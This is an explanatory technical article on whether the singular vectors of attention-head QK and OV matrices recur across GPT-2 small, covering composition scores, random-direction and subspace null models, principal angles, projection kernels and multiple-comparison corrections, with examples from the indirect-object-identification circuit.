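# Do the singular vectors of attention heads recur across a transformer, and what would that mean for circuit analysis?

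## What are the singular vectors of an attention head, and what would it mean for one to recur?

A transformer is the neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) between them process each token separately. Each attention layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers have studied extensively, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total.

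Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reconstruct a transformer's computation from its weights and activations, including the weight matrices of its attention heads. Singular value decomposition splits each matrix into directions in the model's internal space, called singular vectors, and ranks them by strength. If one of those directions recurred in many heads across many layers, it would look like a fixed place where the model stores some piece of information, which a researcher could follow from head to head. Whether trained transformers contain such repeats is an open question, partly because "the same direction" can mean several different things.

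### The residual stream and the two matrices of a head

For each token, the model keeps a vector of d numbers, with d = 768 in GPT-2 small. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but which all layers use to pass information to one another. Whatever a layer adds along some direction stays there until a later layer cancels it.

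The residual stream has no preferred axes. Rotating it, and every matrix that touches it to match, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged (leaving aside layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each layer). A single coordinate of a direction therefore means nothing. Rotation preserves the angle between two directions, so a test of recurrence has to compare angles. Such a test works only within one model, because separately trained models have unrelated axes and comparing their singular vectors directly would be meaningless.

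A head has four weight matrices. In GPT-2 small, W_Q, W_K and W_V each have 64 rows and 768 columns, and they turn a residual vector into a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each. The fourth matrix, W_O, turns 64 numbers back into 768. The head compares the receiving token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and a softmax converts the resulting scores into proportions. The head then mixes the value vectors in those proportions, multiplies the mixture by W_O and adds the result to the receiving token's residual stream.

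Elhage and colleagues point out that the four matrices matter only through two products:

W_QK = W_Q^T W_K

W_OV = W_O W_V

The raw attention score between a receiving token x and an attended token y is x^T W_QK y. If the head attends only to y, it adds the vector W_OV y. The QK matrix therefore determines where information comes from, and the OV matrix determines what information is moved and where it is written. Decomposing these products makes more sense than decomposing the four original matrices, because one can multiply W_Q by any invertible 64-by-64 matrix and undo the change inside W_K without changing any attention score. Doing so would generally change the singular vectors of W_Q but not those of W_QK.

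Both products are 768-by-768 matrices, but each passes its input through only 64 numbers, so its rank (the number of independent directions it can output) is at most 64. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, checked the singular values of GPT-2 small's attention weights and found it reasonable to assume that each head uses the full 64.

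### Measure, scale, write

The singular value decomposition expresses any matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = sum over k of σ_k u_k v_k^T

The vectors v_k have length one and stand at right angles to each other, and so do the vectors u_k. The singular values σ_k are non-negative, and by convention they run from largest to smallest. Applied to an input x, the sum becomes

W x = sum over k of σ_k (v_k · x) u_k

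Each component measures how much of x lies along v_k, multiplies that amount by σ_k, and writes the result along u_k. A head's OV matrix has 64 such components. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) numbers them from zero, so 8.6.2 means the third strongest component of layer 8, head 6.

In the OV matrix, the v_k are read directions, along which the head measures the attended token, and the u_k are write directions, along which it adds to the receiving token. The QK matrix works differently because it writes nothing. Its score expands as

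x^T W_QK y = sum over k of σ_k (u_k · x)(v_k · y)

Here u_k is the read direction for the receiving token, on the query side, and v_k is the read direction for the attended token, on the key side. GPT-2 small has 27,648 read directions and 9,216 write directions in total, all in a 768-dimensional space.

Flipping the signs of u_k and v_k together leaves the head's matrix unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. The sign of a singular vector on its own is therefore arbitrary, so recurrence has to mean agreement up to sign.

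Papers follow different conventions, which can confuse a reader comparing them. Much code stores residual vectors as rows rather than columns, which swaps the left and right singular vectors. In Merullo and colleagues' implementation, a component's write direction is its right singular vector, while in the column convention used above it is the left one. "Read" and "write" mean the same thing in both. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) folds each head's bias terms into its matrices by giving the input an extra coordinate that always equals one, so its singular vectors are not quite those of the weights alone. Merging the learned weights of layer normalisation into the neighbouring matrices also changes the decomposition. Unlike GPT-2 small, many newer models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. Merullo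 and colleagues note that such models have no clean QK matrix to decompose.

### Where two heads meet

An earlier head with OV matrix W_OV adds W_OV x to the residual stream of some token. A head in a later layer, whose matrices are marked with a prime, can use this in three ways. If that token is the one attending, its attention score against another token y contains the term x^T W_OV^T W_QK' y. If it is the token being attended to, the score contains y^T W_QK' W_OV x. If the later head moves information from that token to another, it adds W_OV' W_OV x to the destination. Elhage and colleagues call these query, key and value composition. The matrix product in each case, called the composition matrix, describes the direct path between the two heads and leaves out the MLPs and layer normalisation in between.

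| The earlier head affects the later head's | Composition matrix | Directions that meet in the middle | Directions left on the outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| query | (W_QK')^T W_OV | earlier write, later query-side read | earlier read, later key-side read |
| key | W_QK' W_OV | earlier write, later key-side read | earlier read, later query-side read |
| value | W_OV' W_OV | earlier write, later value read | earlier read, later write |

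To put a number on how strongly two heads compose, Elhage and colleagues use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries of a matrix, which also equals the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. Write A for the earlier factor and B for the later one. The composition score is

‖BA‖ / (‖B‖ ‖A‖)

and it lies between 0 and 1. Substituting the two decompositions shows what goes into it:

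BA = sum over i, j of σ_Bi σ_Aj (v_Bi · u_Aj) u_Bi v_Aj^T

Each write direction u_Aj of the earlier head is paired with each read direction v_Bi of the later head. The strength of the connection between them is their dot product, which is the cosine of the angle between them, multiplied by the two singular values.

A small example shows where this can mislead. Let e1, e2, e3 and e4 be four directions of length one at right angles to each other, and let

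A = 3 e1 e3^T + e2 e4^T

B = 2 e3 e1^T + e4 e2^T

The earlier head measures its input along e3 and e4 and writes along e1 and e2. The later head reads along e1 and e2, exactly where the earlier one wrote. Multiplying out gives

BA = 6 e3 e3^T + e4 e4^T

with norm √37. The factors have norms √10 and √5, so the composition score is √37 / √50, or about 0.86. The two heads communicate through e1 and e2 and through nothing else. Yet neither e1 nor e2 is a singular vector of the product, whose singular vectors are e3 and e4. The multiplication has summed over the meeting point and removed it from view. In fact, one could replace e1 and e2 in both matrices by any other pair of perpendicular unit vectors, and the product and the score would come out the same. No analysis of BA alone can recover the channel.

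So "the same singular vector appears in many composition matrices" could mean two things. It could refer to singular vectors of the products, which show what the earlier head picks up at the start of the path and what comes out at the end. Or it could refer to singular vectors of the factors, at the place where they meet, and these are the ones that would reveal a shared channel. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, and three kinds of composition make that 28,512 products, so it matters a good deal which set of vectors a researcher searches.

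The main published tests work on the factors. Merullo and colleagues take one component of a head at a time and compute its composition score with a whole head in another layer. For component j of the earlier head, σ_Aj cancels and the score reduces to ‖B u_Aj‖ / ‖B‖, which depends on the earlier head only through the write direction u_Aj. Yamagiwa and colleagues compare whole 64-dimensional subspaces of the factors. Ahmad and colleagues test which singular components within a single head a task needs. None of the three compares the singular vectors of the products. The original composition score uses the product but measures only the product's size.

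The reduced formula also shows why a score for whole heads can be hard to interpret. The square of the full score is an average of the squared component scores, weighted by the squared singular values. In the example, the two components score 0.89 and 0.45, and the stronger one mostly determines the full score. In a real head with 64 components, low scores on most components can hide a high score on one. If all 64 had equal strength and 63 of them scored 0.05 while one scored 0.5, the full score would be only 0.08. This fits what Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, where pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score above random heads until the researchers split the matrices into components.

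The composition score can also be misleadingly low. Two heads that share all 64 directions, each with equal singular values, score just 0.125. Yamagiwa and colleagues report that in GPT-2 small, QK norms fall after the first layer and OV norms rise with depth, and that value-composition scores tend to be lower where the norms are larger.

The order of multiplication also matters, because moving a factor from one end of a product to the other preserves the eigenvalues but not the singular values, and so not the norm. Elhage and colleagues had moved a factor this way in their code to save computation, and had to correct their first diagram of composition scores, which covered a two-layer model. The corrected diagram still showed the main result, that a head attending to the previous token feeds the keys of induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what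 followed it. It also showed more composition than the first diagram, with two of the induction heads also relying on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### A circuit with known parts

Most attempts to link singular vectors to behaviour use indirect object identification (IOI) as their test case. In this task, the model has to continue "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, and they traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. The circuit finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John", attend back to the first, and signal the repetition. Inhibition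 heads act at the end of the sentence, attend to the second "John", and alter the queries of the name mover heads so that they avoid that name. The name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Merullo and colleagues take their examples of composition from the IOI circuit. The duplicate token head 3.0 affects the values of inhibition heads such as 7.9, and the inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 affect the queries of the name mover 9.9. For key composition, they use the previous-token head 4.11 and the induction head 5.5. The nodes of this circuit are whole heads. Wang and colleagues note that an older definition of a circuit uses features as nodes, meaning directions that represent some property of the input. Shared singular vectors are interesting largely because they might connect the description in terms of heads to the one in terms of features.

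### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who reports that "directions recur across heads" could have any of these in mind:

1. The same individual vector is a singular vector of several heads.
2. Several heads use the same subspace.
3. The write direction of one head matches a read direction of another.
4. Several heads have the same function.

In the strict sense, singular vectors recur when a singular vector of one head has a cosine near 1 or −1 with a singular vector of another, and this happens more often than a stated model of chance predicts. A careful report also specifies whether each vector compared is one its head reads along or writes along, because a shared read direction is a different finding from a shared write direction.

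Two heads can write to the same subspace without sharing any singular vector. If one head writes along e1 and e2, and another along (e1 + e2)/√2 and (e1 − e2)/√2, every cosine between the two lists has absolute value 0.71. A search for near-identical vectors finds no match, although the two heads can write exactly the same set of outputs. Principal angles are the proper measure here. The first is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other, and each later angle is the smallest between unit vectors orthogonal to those already chosen. If the columns of U and U' are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of U^T U'. Yamagiwa and colleagues call the sum of the squared cosines the projection kernel. It runs from 0 to 64 for heads in GPT-2 small and does not depend on the choice of basis. Conversely,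 two heads could share one singular vector exactly and be otherwise orthogonal. Their projection kernel would then be 1, which is less than unrelated heads typically reach by chance.

The projection kernel also ignores how strongly a head uses each direction. In the example of A and B, if the earlier head swaps its outputs so that its strong component writes along e2 and its weak one along e1, the subspaces still coincide and the projection kernel is still 2, the maximum here. But the composition score drops from 0.86 to 0.51, because the strong component now writes along the direction that the later head reads weakly. The two measures can also disagree in real weights. Across all earlier-later pairs in GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues found rank correlations between them of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the ones a circuit analyst would look at, the correlations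 fell to between −0.25 and 0.19.

A match between one head's write direction and another head's read direction is evidence of communication, even if the two heads share no write direction and no read direction. This is the case in the worked example, where A writes along e1 and B reads along e1. A shared channel in the full sense would require several heads that write along the same direction and several later heads that read along it.

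Function is the loosest of the four, and heads can share a function without sharing directions, and vice versa. In the IOI circuit, induction heads and duplicate token heads both signal that "John" has occurred before, but duplicate token heads attend to the first "John", while induction heads attend to the token after it. Sharing this function does not require them to share singular vectors.

The IOI circuit also has heads with opposite functions whose directions might well agree. Wang and colleagues applied each name mover's OV matrix to a name and found that name among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time. They also found negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. When they reversed the sign of those heads' OV matrices, the same test gave 98%. Multiplying a matrix by −1 preserves its singular values and changes its singular vectors only in sign,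 so a comparison that ignores signs cannot tell a copying head from its exact negative. Telling them apart requires looking at u and v as a pair.

A single head may also have several functions. Ahmad and colleagues trained a mask that keeps as few singular components as possible while preserving the model's predictions. They report that heads with a single label, such as "name mover", perform several overlapping subfunctions along separate singular directions. If that is right, two heads with the same label might share the direction for one subfunction and differ on the rest.

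### Why expect recurrence at all?

The usual argument for recurrence starts from the fact that attention heads get all their input from the shared residual stream. Many researchers think that a model represents a feature, such as "this token has occurred before", as a direction in that stream. If so, a head that produces the feature has to write along that direction, and every head that uses the feature has to read along it. Since many heads need the same information, the same direction should recur across their weights.

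There are other reasons to expect repeats that depend less on features of this kind. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings, the vectors the model starts with, and unembeddings, which turn the final vector into predictions, mostly occupy a small fraction of the available dimensions. Heads that copy words would therefore tend to read from and write to those same dimensions. They also saw hints that some heads erase information by reading along a direction and writing its negative, which requires reusing the direction of the information being erased.

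None of this makes individual singular vectors match across heads. The argument from features holds only if a head's decomposition gives the feature its own singular vector, and the head might instead spread the feature over several. Whether singular vectors correspond to features is an empirical question.

Elhage and colleagues stress that heads use small subspaces of the residual stream and can easily share it without overlapping. The 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small have 12 × 64 = 768 write directions between them, just enough to fill the residual stream with no overlap. The whole model has twelve times as many write directions as the stream has dimensions, so some overlap between layers is unavoidable, whatever the model has learned.

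## How alike would the directions of unrelated heads look by chance?

Some overlap between heads is unavoidable, so a resemblance counts as recurrence only if it is closer than unrelated heads would produce by chance. Estimating that chance level requires a null model, which is a procedure for generating unrelated directions. The same match can look impossible or ordinary depending on which null model is used.

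### Two random directions

Suppose every singular vector points in a random direction, with all directions equally likely. If we rotate the space so that one vector lies along the first axis, its cosine with a second vector is the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, which is about 0.036 for d = 768.

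Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) give the exact distribution of the angle θ between two random directions in d dimensions in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*. Its density is proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2), which in high dimensions is tiny except near 90 degrees. They also prove that the angle, suitably rescaled, approaches a normal distribution as d grows. In GPT-2 small, where d is 768, about 95% of random pairs would have a cosine between −0.07 and 0.07.

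A search for recurrence looks for the best match, however, and the best of many random cosines is much larger than a typical one. Two heads with 64 write directions each give 64 × 64 = 4,096 cosines. A normally distributed number strays more than 3.67 standard deviations from its mean about once in 4,096 draws, so the best match between two unrelated heads should have an absolute cosine of about 3.67 × 0.036, or 0.13. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, counting pairs within a layer, which makes about 42 million cosines between write directions. The once-in-42-million level lies 5.58 standard deviations out, at a cosine of about 0.20. (These figures are arithmetic, as are the other chance levels below that come without a source.)

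Cai and colleagues also prove a limit theorem for the smallest angle among n random vectors. For GPT-2 small's 9,216 write directions and d = 768, it gives the same 0.20 for the best match, with a 5% chance that the best match exceeds 0.22. The theorem assumes independent vectors. Write directions from the same head break this assumption because they are exactly perpendicular to each other, but such pairs make up less than 1% of the total.

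The best match among random directions grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. Comparing all 36,864 read and write directions with each other, about 680 million pairs, raises it only to a cosine of about 0.22, far below the cosine near 1 that strict recurrence requires. Searching through millions of pairs could therefore turn up two heads whose write directions have a cosine of 0.2 by chance, but not 0.9. A cosine of 0.2 would be 5.5 standard deviations from zero for a pair chosen in advance, but it is about what one should expect from the best pair in the whole model.

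### Two random subspaces

Unrelated heads look much more alike by chance when we compare whole subspaces instead of individual directions. If we pick one write direction of a head, the closest of an unrelated head's 64 write directions will have a cosine of only about 0.09 with it. But the second head can write along any combination of its 64 directions. The squared cosine with the best combination is the sum of the 64 separate squared cosines. This sum averages 64/768, so the cosine is about 0.29. If we can also choose any combination of the first head's directions, the best pair reaches about 0.55.

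That last figure comes from random matrix theory. The entries of the 64-by-64 matrix U^T U' are the cosines between the two sets of basis vectors, and its singular values are the cosines of the principal angles. For unrelated heads the entries are random, with standard deviation 0.036. The Marchenko-Pastur law describes the singular values of a large matrix with independent random entries. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) uses this law to find traces of learning in transformer weights. Under the law, the largest singular value of an m-by-m matrix whose entries have standard deviation s is near 2s√m, which here is 2 × 0.036 × 8, or about 0.58. The actual value is slightly lower because the basis vectors are perpendicular and have length one, so the entries of U^T U' are not quite independent.

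Aubrun (2021), in *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections*, derived the limiting law exactly. Write a for the fraction of the space that each subspace fills, here 64/768 = 1/12. As the dimensions grow, the squared cosines of the principal angles spread out between 0 and 4a(1−a), so the largest cosine should be near

2√(a(1−a)) = 0.55

which corresponds to an angle of about 56 degrees. From Aubrun's density one can also calculate that about 12 of the 64 principal angles should have a cosine above 0.4, and about three a cosine above 0.5. The theorem describes the histogram of all the angles in the limit, and a single stray pair could lie outside it without affecting the result, so 0.55 is a good estimate for the best pair rather than a proven value.

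Pooling heads raises the similarity expected by chance. Three heads together span 192 dimensions, a quarter of the space, and two unrelated groups of three would contain a pair of directions with a cosine near 0.87. With six heads in each group, each group fills half the space, and Aubrun shows that the principal angles are then spread evenly between 0 and 90 degrees, so the two groups contain nearly identical directions by chance. A claim that "the inhibition heads and the name movers share a direction" should therefore be compared with a chance level that accounts for the number of heads in each group.

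The projection kernel adds up all 64 squared cosines, and its chance distribution is much narrower than that of the single best pair. Yamagiwa and colleagues derive it by rotating the space so that the first subspace lies along the first 64 axes. The projection kernel then equals the sum of the squared entries in one 64-by-64 corner of a random orthogonal matrix. Each squared entry averages 1/d, and there are d_head² of them, where d_head is the number of dimensions per head. This gives

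mean = d_head² / d

variance = 2 d_head² (d − d_head)² / (d² (d − 1)(d + 2))

The entries are slightly dependent, since every row and column of an orthogonal matrix has length one. But their covariances are smaller than their variances by a factor of at least about d, so the sum is approximately normal, much as it would be if the entries were independent. Yamagiwa and colleagues simulated 100,000 pairs of subspaces with GPT-2 small's dimensions and found a close fit to a normal distribution, though they do not prove normality.

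For GPT-2 small, the mean is 5.33 and the standard deviation is 0.11. The paper also gives a simple interpretation of the mean. If you pick 64 of 768 boxes at random, then pick 64 again from all 768, the two picks will share 5.33 boxes on average. The standard deviation is so small because the projection kernel combines 4,096 cosines, whose fluctuations mostly cancel.

In larger models, the directions of unrelated heads would look less alike by chance. The last column below shows the same quantities for d = 4,096 and 128 dimensions per head. The whole-model figure in that column uses, for example, 32 layers of 32 heads.

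| Chance level for random directions | d = 768, d_head = 64 | d = 4,096, d_head = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of one cosine | 0.036 | 0.016 |
| Best match between the singular vectors of two heads | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Best match between singular vectors in the whole model | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| One given vector and the closest direction in another head's subspace | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Closest pair of directions in two heads' subspaces | 0.55 | 0.35 |
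| Projection kernel, mean | 5.33 | 4.00 |
| Projection kernel, standard deviation | 0.11 | 0.04 |

Whether a cosine of 0.4 between two heads is notable depends on which directions are being compared. It is far above chance for two singular vectors of GPT-2 small, but lower than unrelated heads would show for the best-aligned directions of two subspaces.

### Five meanings of "unrelated"

So far "unrelated" has meant that all directions are equally likely. Trained heads could depart from this for many reasons, only some of which involve shared features. Stricter null models randomise less of the real model's structure.

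| Null model | What it holds fixed | What a rejection shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors, all directions equally likely | The number of heads and dimensions | The directions are not spread evenly over the space |
| Untrained model | The architecture, the initialisation and the analysis code | Training produced the match |
| Trained singular values, randomly rotated vectors | How strongly each head uses its components | The match depends on where the vectors point, and not only on a few dominant components |
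| Vectors drawn from the residual stream's covariance | Which directions vary most across text | The heads agree by more than a common pull towards those directions |
| Head labels shuffled within layers | Every trained vector and the layer it belongs to | Particular heads match each other better than other heads from the same layers do |

Rejecting the model of evenly spread random vectors proves the least. Cai and colleagues propose the smallest angle in a set of vectors as a test for even spread, so a researcher who finds a surprisingly close pair of singular vectors has run that test. It would give the same result if every head in the transformer leaned slightly towards one uninteresting direction.

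Ordinary random initialisation favours no direction, so an untrained GPT-2 small should give about the same cosines as random vectors. Staats and colleagues checked something close to this in Pythia, an open language model with public checkpoints from throughout training. They found no overlap at the start of training between the singular vectors of its weight matrices and the main directions of its activations.

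An untrained model is still worth analyzing because it reveals matches that the architecture or the code forces. Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, which Yamagiwa and colleagues study, has 14 query heads per layer but only two sets of key and value weights. Query heads that share a set therefore have identical key subspaces, and a projection kernel of 64, even before training. If the baseline were evenly spread random vectors, this forced match would look like a major discovery.

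*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this kind of test for interpretability results in general. Its title alludes to a demonstration in brain imaging, in which a large number of uncorrected comparisons produced apparent neural activity in a dead salmon. A researcher computes some statistic on the trained model, repeats the whole analysis on B randomised models, and takes as the p-value

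(1 + number of randomised models with a statistic at least as large) / (B + 1)

According to the paper, no dead-salmon artefacts can remain if the randomisation re-initialises all the weights. This is true of patterns that the method would find in any random network. But training can also make heads match for an uninteresting reason, such as by pulling them all towards the directions in which the activations vary most. Untrained models lack that pull, so comparing against them cannot rule out this explanation.

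A random baseline can keep each head's trained singular values and rotate only its singular vectors. Keeping the singular values doesn't change the chance level for a plain cosine or the projection kernel, since neither depends on them. The composition score does depend on them, because its square is an average of squared cosines weighted by the singular values. But each squared cosine averages 1/d under random rotation, so the squared score also averages 1/d, whatever the weights are. In GPT-2 small, the chance level of the composition score is therefore about 0.036.

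The weights affect how much the score varies by chance. If all 64 components of both heads are equally strong, the score averages over 4,096 cosines and nearly always stays within a few per cent of 0.036. If a single component dominates each head, the score is effectively one cosine and exceeds 0.07 about one time in 20. A score of 0.07 can therefore plausibly arise by chance for one pair of heads but be practically impossible for another. Comparing each pair with rotated copies of its own matrices accounts for this difference.

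Elhage and colleagues made a simpler correction. From each composition score in their two-layer model, they subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. This doesn't account for how much the random scores vary, so a positive remainder could still be due to chance. They also remark that most of the heads composed much less than random matrices do. If so, training can move heads' subspaces further apart than chance would, and a pair that scores at chance level may be unusually well connected for a trained model. However, the remark accompanied a diagram that they later had to correct, and they did not revisit the remark when they corrected it.

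**Covariance.** The covariance matrix C of the residual stream records how much the stream varies along each direction over a sample of text. In a trained model some directions vary far more than others, and heads could all lean towards those without sharing any particular piece of information. To see how much resemblance this would create, one can draw random vectors from a normal distribution with covariance C. For two independent draws x and y, the expected value of (x · y)² is tr(C²), where tr stands for the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The expected squared length of each vector is tr(C). As long as the lengths do not vary much, the expected squared cosine is therefore approximately

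tr(C²) / tr(C)²

If the stream varies equally in all directions, this reduces to 1/d. Its inverse can be read as an effective number of dimensions.

Suppose ten directions account for half the variance in equal shares and the other 758 account for the rest. The effective number of dimensions is then about 40 instead of 768, and a typical cosine is 0.16 instead of 0.036. A cosine of 0.2 would be highly significant for a pair of evenly spread vectors chosen in advance, but it is unremarkable here.

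The formula works for comparing one vector per head, such as each head's strongest write direction. It overestimates the similarity between complete heads, because 64 perpendicular vectors cannot all fit in ten dimensions. Complete heads require a simulation that draws 64 vectors from the distribution, makes them perpendicular to each other one after another, and measures the cosines.

Staats and colleagues provide evidence that trained weights tend to align with the high-variance directions. For each singular vector on the input side of a weight matrix, they found the closest eigenvector of the covariance of the matrix's input activations. In one MLP matrix of BERT, a language model with d = 768, the singular vectors with unusually large or small singular values had cosines above 0.5 with an eigenvector, whereas the largest of 768 random cosines would be about 0.12. The query, key and value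 matrices in Pythia and Llama also overlapped strongly with the eigenvectors, mainly for their largest singular values. In Pythia, the overlap appeared within the first 1,000 training steps. Staats and colleagues decomposed each layer's matrices with all heads combined, so their figures do not carry over directly to the QK and OV matrices of single heads. Still, their results make it hard to defend using evenly spread vectors as the only comparison for read directions.

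For write directions, the covariance null model has the opposite weakness, because the heads themselves produce part of the variance. If many heads write along the same direction, the stream varies more along it, and vectors drawn from C favour that direction too. The null model can therefore hide the shared channel that the test is meant to find. Failing to reject it means that the match is no larger than expected from the covariance, but a shared channel could still be the cause of that covariance. Measuring C at a layer before the heads in question could reduce the problem, though earlier heads may have used the same channel.

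The strictest of the five comparisons, **shuffled labels**, uses only the heads' real directions. It keeps each head's 64 directions together and reassigns the heads' names at random within each layer. To test whether the inhibition heads of the IOI circuit write where the name movers read, a researcher computes the average match for those heads, then repeats the calculation many times, substituting other heads from the same layers. Any general resemblance between the layers affects the real and shuffled averages equally, so only a special relation between the named heads can make the averages differ.

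The test can detect only matches that some heads have and others lack. If one direction recurred in every head of the model, shuffling the labels would leave the average unchanged, and the test would miss it. The test also has little power for single pairs. The duplicate token head 3.0 and the inhibition head 7.9 come from layers of 12 heads each, which allows only 144 possible substitutions, so the smallest possible p-value for that pair is 1/144, or about 0.007.

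A researcher should therefore choose the null model to fit the claim. Label shuffling suits a claim about a circuit, but testing whether a direction is common to the whole network requires the covariance null model, and the reservation about write directions still applies.

### Counting the comparisons

Among the 42 million cosines between write directions, about 2.1 million would exceed the usual 5% threshold of ±0.07 by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For evenly spread vectors, this raises the threshold to a cosine of about 0.22, which agrees with the limit theorem of Cai and colleagues.

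No such formula is available for the other null models, so they have to be simulated. The p-value in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cannot be smaller than 1/(B + 1), where B is the number of randomised models. Testing each of the 10,296 pairs of heads separately would therefore require more than 200,000 randomised models for any pair to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. A few hundred or a thousand are enough if the statistic is instead the best match anywhere in the model. This value is computed for each randomised model, and any observed pair whose match exceeds 95% of the values is significant after accounting for all the comparisons.

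The count has to include every comparison the researcher tried. Yamagiwa and colleagues compare query, key, value and output weights in all 16 ordered combinations, and someone who reports only the most striking combination has made 16 times as many comparisons as they report. This matters little for single cosines, because the best match expected by chance grows very slowly with the number of comparisons.

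Matching pairs are also not independent, because ten heads that share one direction produce 45 of them. A hundred matches could therefore be a hundred separate coincidences, each between two heads, or could come from only two or three directions shared by many heads. These cases would have quite different implications for a circuit. It is more informative to group the matching vectors into clusters and report how many heads and layers each cluster covers.

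### Significant and still trivial

For subspaces, the larger problem is that almost any deviation from chance is statistically significant. Suppose two heads in GPT-2 small have a projection kernel of 5.87, which is 10% above the chance level. That is nearly five standard deviations above chance and exceeds the Bonferroni-corrected threshold for all 10,296 pairs, which is about 5.81. But the average squared cosine is only 0.092, compared with 0.083 by chance. On a scale where 0 is the chance level and 1 means identical subspaces, this pair is at 0.01. Averages over the whole model are even more sensitive. The standard error of the mean over all pairs would be about 0.001, so a mean of 5.34 instead of 5.33 would be highly significant.

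In trained models the departures from chance are larger than that, but the same caution applies. Yamagiwa and colleagues report a mean of 7.65 for comparisons between weights of the same type in GPT-2 small, which is 21 standard deviations above chance for a single pair but only about 4% of the way from chance to identical subspaces. They warn against using their normal distribution for significance tests and recommend building a baseline from the observed weights instead. Even the combination of weights in GPT-2 small that comes closest to the normal distribution has a visibly different spread.

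Very different kinds of overlap can also produce the same large projection kernel. If two heads share exactly one direction and are otherwise unrelated, their projection kernel will be about 6.17, almost eight standard deviations above chance. This would count as recurrence in the strict sense if the direction is a singular vector of both heads. But the kernel can reach 6.17 too if the cosines of all 64 principal angles are slightly above chance. The individual angles distinguish the two cases, because the largest cosine is 1 when the heads share a direction and not far above the chance value of 0.55 when the overlap is spread across many directions.

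For single vectors, the cosine itself is the natural effect size. A cosine of 0.25 between two write directions exceeds the whole-model threshold of 0.22, and chance would produce one that large in well under 1% of models. But if one head writes along a direction and another reads along a direction with a cosine of 0.25 to it, the second head picks up only a quarter of the signal's amplitude, or 6% of its squared length. Whether this is enough to affect the second head depends on the strength of the signal and on what else the head reads along that direction, neither of which a p-value measures.

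## Why might singular vectors match without a shared feature, or differ despite one?

Two heads can have singular vectors with a cosine of 0.95, far higher than chance would produce, and still share no feature. Matrix multiplication, the statistics of the residual stream and the model's architecture can all make vectors match. Two heads can also read exactly the same feature without having any matching singular vectors. Most of these problems can be controlled for, and the controls can be combined into a single test for GPT-2 small.

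### One head counted many times

A search through the singular vectors of composition matrices will find repeats because many of those matrices contain the same head. A layer-0 head of GPT-2 small is the earlier head in 132 of the 9,504 earlier-later pairs, one for each head in the eleven layers above it. With three kinds of composition, that makes 396 products BA in which A comes from that head. Each product depends on its input only through A's 64 read directions, so the right singular vectors with nonzero singular values all lie in the same 64-dimensional space.

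This crowding alone raises the cosines. Two random directions have a typical cosine of 0.125 in 64 dimensions, compared with 0.036 in 768. If the singular vectors of two of these products were placed at random within the common space, their best match would still have a cosine of about 0.44, compared with 0.13 for two unrelated heads.

The repeats become nearly exact when A's first singular value is much larger than the others. The product BA turns A's first read direction v_1 into σ_1 B u_1, a vector of length σ_1 b_1, where b_1 is the length of B u_1. It cannot turn any unit vector perpendicular to v_1 into one longer than σ_2 b_max, where b_max is the largest singular value of B. The top right singular vector of BA is the unit vector that the product stretches most, so the product must stretch it at least as much as v_1. If θ is the angle between the two, then

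σ_1 b_1 cos θ + σ_2 b_max sin θ ≥ σ_1 b_1

which rearranges to

tan(θ/2) ≤ (σ_2 / σ_1) (b_max / b_1)

Suppose σ_1 is ten times σ_2, and the later head responds to u_1 at half its maximum strength. The right-hand side is then 0.2, and the top right singular vector of the product has a cosine of at least 0.92 with v_1. The same holds for every later head that responds to u_1 at least this strongly. A researcher could therefore find the same direction in hundreds of composition matrices across eleven layers, even though it comes from a single head.

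Similarly, on the output side, products that share a later head and a kind of composition have their left singular vectors in a common 64-dimensional space. GPT-2 small's 28,512 products form about 406 million pairs. About 3.9 million of these share an earlier head, and 1.3 million share a later head and a kind of composition.

Counting distinct heads instead of products solves this, because a direction found in 396 products that share an earlier head then counts once. Directly comparing the singular vectors of the 144 heads avoids the problem.

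### Heads that receive the same inputs

All 12 heads in a layer receive the same inputs, and heads in neighbouring layers receive similar ones. Gradient descent changes a weight matrix by a sum of terms g x^T, where x is an input to the matrix and g is the gradient at its output. Each row of the update is therefore a combination of the inputs, and directions along which the inputs are large contribute most. As a result, heads that do quite different things could acquire similar read directions.

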